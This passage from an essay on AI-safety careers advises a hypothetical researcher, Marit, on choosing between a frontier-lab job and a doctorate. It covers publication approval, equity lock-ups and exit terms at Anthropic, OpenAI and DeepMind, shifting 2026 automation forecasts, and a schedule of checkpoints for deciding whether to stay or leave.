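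A six-month delay would do Marit little harm, because if she left after five years, only her last few papers would still be waiting. A refusal would be much worse, because she would have nothing to show for the project. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have published comparable rules, so she would have to ask how many papers her team submitted for approval last year, how many came out, and how long it took. If the answers are bad, she could release a test or a software tool, or get her name on a section of a model's safety report.

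### Shares and exit terms

Lab shares are a poor way to save for a long timeline. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate its own AI research, and that the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic has also committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel.

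If automation stalls, Anthropic's share price could fall just when Marit needs money to retrain, though the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, which could help it through a downturn. Her shares may be worth a fortune if automation comes early, but she would have little use for the money.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, a fall of 21%, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That was still above the $83 the first investors paid.

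Most employees couldn't have sold much in that time. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, early in 2027. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that most will then have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days before selling. They can make these plans only in a five-day window around each set of quarterly results, so anyone who might leave in the autumn should arrange a sale in the summer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the restrictions on early sales also cover former employees, so leaving doesn't let them sell any sooner.

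Many employees don't want to sell their shares. When Anthropic let staff sell to investors this spring, they offered less than the $6 billion that buyers wanted, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. Those who held on did well. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing, more than four times the $350 billion valuation, though each share rose by less because Anthropic had issued new ones. Still, a fall would have hurt both their shares and their job security.

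Employees can also give shares away. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that lets staff vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz says the company allocates these special shares almost entirely according to how many ordinary shares each person has pledged to charity, so pledging gives an employee a small formal say in the company.

OpenAI has made it cheaper to leave early. New staff used to wait a year before they earned any shares. The company cut the wait to six months in April 2025 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says*, 2025) and abolished it that December. It said it wanted new people to take risks without fearing dismissal before they had earned anything (Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025). In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6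 billion of OpenAI shares to investors, an average of nearly $11 million each, and about 75 reached the $30 million limit (Augment, *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, 2026).

DeepMind mainly restricts where people can go when they leave. Some staff in Britain can't join a rival for months, and some senior researchers face a full year on paid leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A researcher who began that year in mid-2028 could miss the arrival of automated research if it came in early 2029. If timelines are long, the year might be a good time to build technical depth, provided her contract lets her do research elsewhere.

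### What it costs to leave after five years

Suppose it is early 2032, full automation hasn't arrived, and Marit has spent five years at a lab. If she started a doctorate that autumn, she would finish around mid-2037. On the short-leaning weights, the chance that automation hasn't arrived is about 46% by mid-2032 and 32% by mid-2037. If it hasn't arrived by mid-2032, the chance that it comes before she finishes is 1 − (32 ÷ 46), or about 30%. If she had started in 2027, the chance of automation arriving before she finished would have been 54%.

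For someone who leans toward short timelines, waiting makes the doctorate a much safer bet, because the years she was most worried about will have passed. Under the broad weights, waiting hardly matters, since the chance is 26% if she starts in 2027 and about 29% if she starts in 2032. By 2032 she would have five more years of evidence and should use new weights anyway.

The doctorate would also cost her nearly $1.8 million in pre-tax income over five years if the lab paid $400,000 a year and the university $45,000 (both figures are invented). But if she could live on $90,000 a year, she would need only $225,000 from savings, which she could easily have saved from a lab salary. She would also need referees who could describe her research, and they are hard to find if all of it is confidential.

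A permanent university post usually requires a doctorate and a list of publications, so Marit couldn't go straight to one. The move is much easier for people who already have a post. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, spent about two years at OpenAI on leave from the University of Texas at Austin and went back to his professorship in 2024.

Government institutes care more about experience with frontier models. They pay much less than labs, may require citizenship or security clearance, and may not want staff to hold shares in the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving, one of Resolution's founders, worked at DeepMind before he joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, works one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and sits on OpenAI's board. Few people could arrange that, but it shows that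 working with a lab doesn't have to be a full-time job.

A non-profit may ask a new hire to be financially independent of the lab. Mother Jones reports that critics already question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic, because it relies on the company's cooperation. Hiring someone who holds a lot of Anthropic shares and can't sell them would give those critics another reason to doubt its independence.

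When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its exit agreement, though he said the shares he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He could afford to refuse, but many people in his position would have signed.

Returning to a lab later would also be difficult. Competition for jobs at Anthropic is so strong that some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching (Fortune, 2026). Marit would have an easier time than most applicants if she had published work and former colleagues at the lab, but she couldn't count on getting her old seniority back.

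### Why a new forecast isn't enough

Because a switch costs this much, Marit shouldn't make one every time a forecast moves. Forecasts moved a lot in 2026.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared AI progress with their group's 2025 scenario, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Progress on the things they could measure was about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

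The biggest change came in November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research by an amount their scenario didn't reach until five months later. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

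Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus users' date for "weakly general AI" got later, while the AI Futures Project's medians got earlier. The Metaculus question depends on a fixed list of tests, so the two groups were forecasting different milestones and both could have been reading the evidence sensibly. But someone who followed the AI Futures Project would have felt more pressure to join a lab than someone who followed Metaculus.

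Forecasters also sometimes revise their views to catch up with evidence that was already public. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, six weeks before METR's report. He changed his own view only slightly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and also bad if it has no fallback in case superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027.

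Marit's table can include the time and standing she would lose by switching plans. If *p* is the chance of automation before early 2031, position-first scores 5.25*p* − 2.25 points more than the mixed plan, which is zero at the 43% break-even point. Suppose the loss from switching in either direction is 0.5 points, an invented figure. She should then move from mixed to position-first only if *p* rises above 52%, and back only if it falls below 33%. Between those figures she should keep her current plan, even if her estimate rises from 35% to 50%.

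Someone who accepts the November forecast puts the probability well above 52%, and with these payoffs should give up most of the reserved day. That would help a newcomer little, though, if automation came as early as 2027.

### What to check, and how often

Marit could review her plan every March and September. Fixed dates would keep her from deciding whether to change course in the week after alarming news. Lifland and colleagues warned that their November forecast might contain modelling errors because they had hurried to publish it, and people will have had time to find any by March. She should review the plan sooner if her team loses its leader, computing power or purpose.

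The most useful check is whether agents can finish open-ended research that experts accept. Marit could give agents questions her colleagues have answered but not yet published, and ask an expert to grade the results without knowing who did the work. She would need more than a few questions, because agents with a true success rate of 20% have a 59% chance of getting at least one of four right, which could look like a breakthrough. With eight questions and a pass mark of four, those agents would pass only about 6% of the time, while agents with a 60% success rate would pass 83% of the time.

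The amount of human help that agents need is easier to track, but it can be misleading. Fewer interventions may mean that the agents have improved or that people have stopped checking. One engineer at Anthropic compared using Claude to using Google Maps, which the engineer at first used only for unfamiliar routes but now follows on the daily commute, trusting that it has compared the alternatives. At each review, Marit could compare tasks of the same kind and length and have someone examine a random sample of the finished work in full. She should also count the time people spend cleaning up afterwards, because some of Anthropic's staff spent longer on tasks when they used Claude.

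Records of real work are a better guide to AI progress than public benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. On OpenAI's internal work, that length grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the fastest progress, so he and METR may be describing different companies. Marit could see records of real work for her own team, which is an advantage of working inside the lab.

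She also has to check whether her employer still leads, which can change quickly. In late 2025, DeepMind's Gemini 3 beat all its rivals and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. By August 2026, Gemini 3's successor had missed three release dates, and engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to make coding a priority. An employee who judged DeepMind on either date alone could easily have got the next year wrong. Hiring figures help a little. According to Nolan, in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. But a company can grow while it loses strength in a particular field. At DeepMind, specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of recent leavers and 15.6% of recent joiners.

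Funding is the signal closest to Marit's own job. She should choose one measure, such as her team's quarterly share of the company's research chip-hours, and keep using it to avoid the kind of confusion that arose over the Superalignment team's 20%.

| What Marit finds at two reviews in a row | What she could do |
|---|---|
| Agents pass the eight-question test | Spend most of the reserved day on directing agents |
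| Agents need as much help as a year ago | Keep the day, or ask for more time |
| The lab has fallen behind, but the team still has its chips | Stay, and talk to people at the new leader |
| The team's share of chips has fallen by a third | Look for another team, then another employer |
| She has lost more than half of the reserved days | Renegotiate, or admit that she is on the position-first plan |

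### Leaving too soon and staying too long

It makes sense to wait for two reviews because a single bad year is weak evidence of a problem. Suppose one year in four is slow even at a lab where things are going well (an invented figure). Over five years, there is a 76% chance of at least one slow year but only a 20% chance of two in a row. Someone who leaves after the first would probably give up a good position for no reason. When something is wrong, waiting for the second review can delay leaving by up to a year.

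People who are about to make this mistake tend to talk about recent events, such as a missed release, a fall in the share price or a failed project, and often have no particular job to go to. Marit could ask whether she would have predicted a year like this when she joined. If so, she hasn't learned anything new from it. She should also ask whether only her own work has slowed or the whole field has. A slowdown across the field is partly a reason to stay, because labs will still need people to supervise agents.

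Staying to avoid admitting a mistake is harder to notice, because no event marks it. In 2028 she might think automation is three years away, and in 2032 she might still think it is three years away. Her reasons for staying might change from directing automated research to the salary, the colleagues or the next block of shares. She may have published nothing for two years and still say she is following the mixed plan. The simplest test is whether she would accept her current job, with its current team and budget, if the lab offered it to her for the first time today.

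Alex Turner's departure from DeepMind doesn't look like either mistake. He had worked on its AI safety team for more than two years when he resigned in June 2026 over the company's deal to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. He had spent months arguing against the deal inside the company and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then the chief scientist. Turner could name the decision he objected to and what he had done to change it, which someone leaving after a slow year usually can't do.

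Before she starts, Marit could write down what would make her leave and what would make her stay, with dates, and give a copy to someone outside the company. A friend who chose the doctorate would be best, since that friend has no reason to want her choice to have been right.
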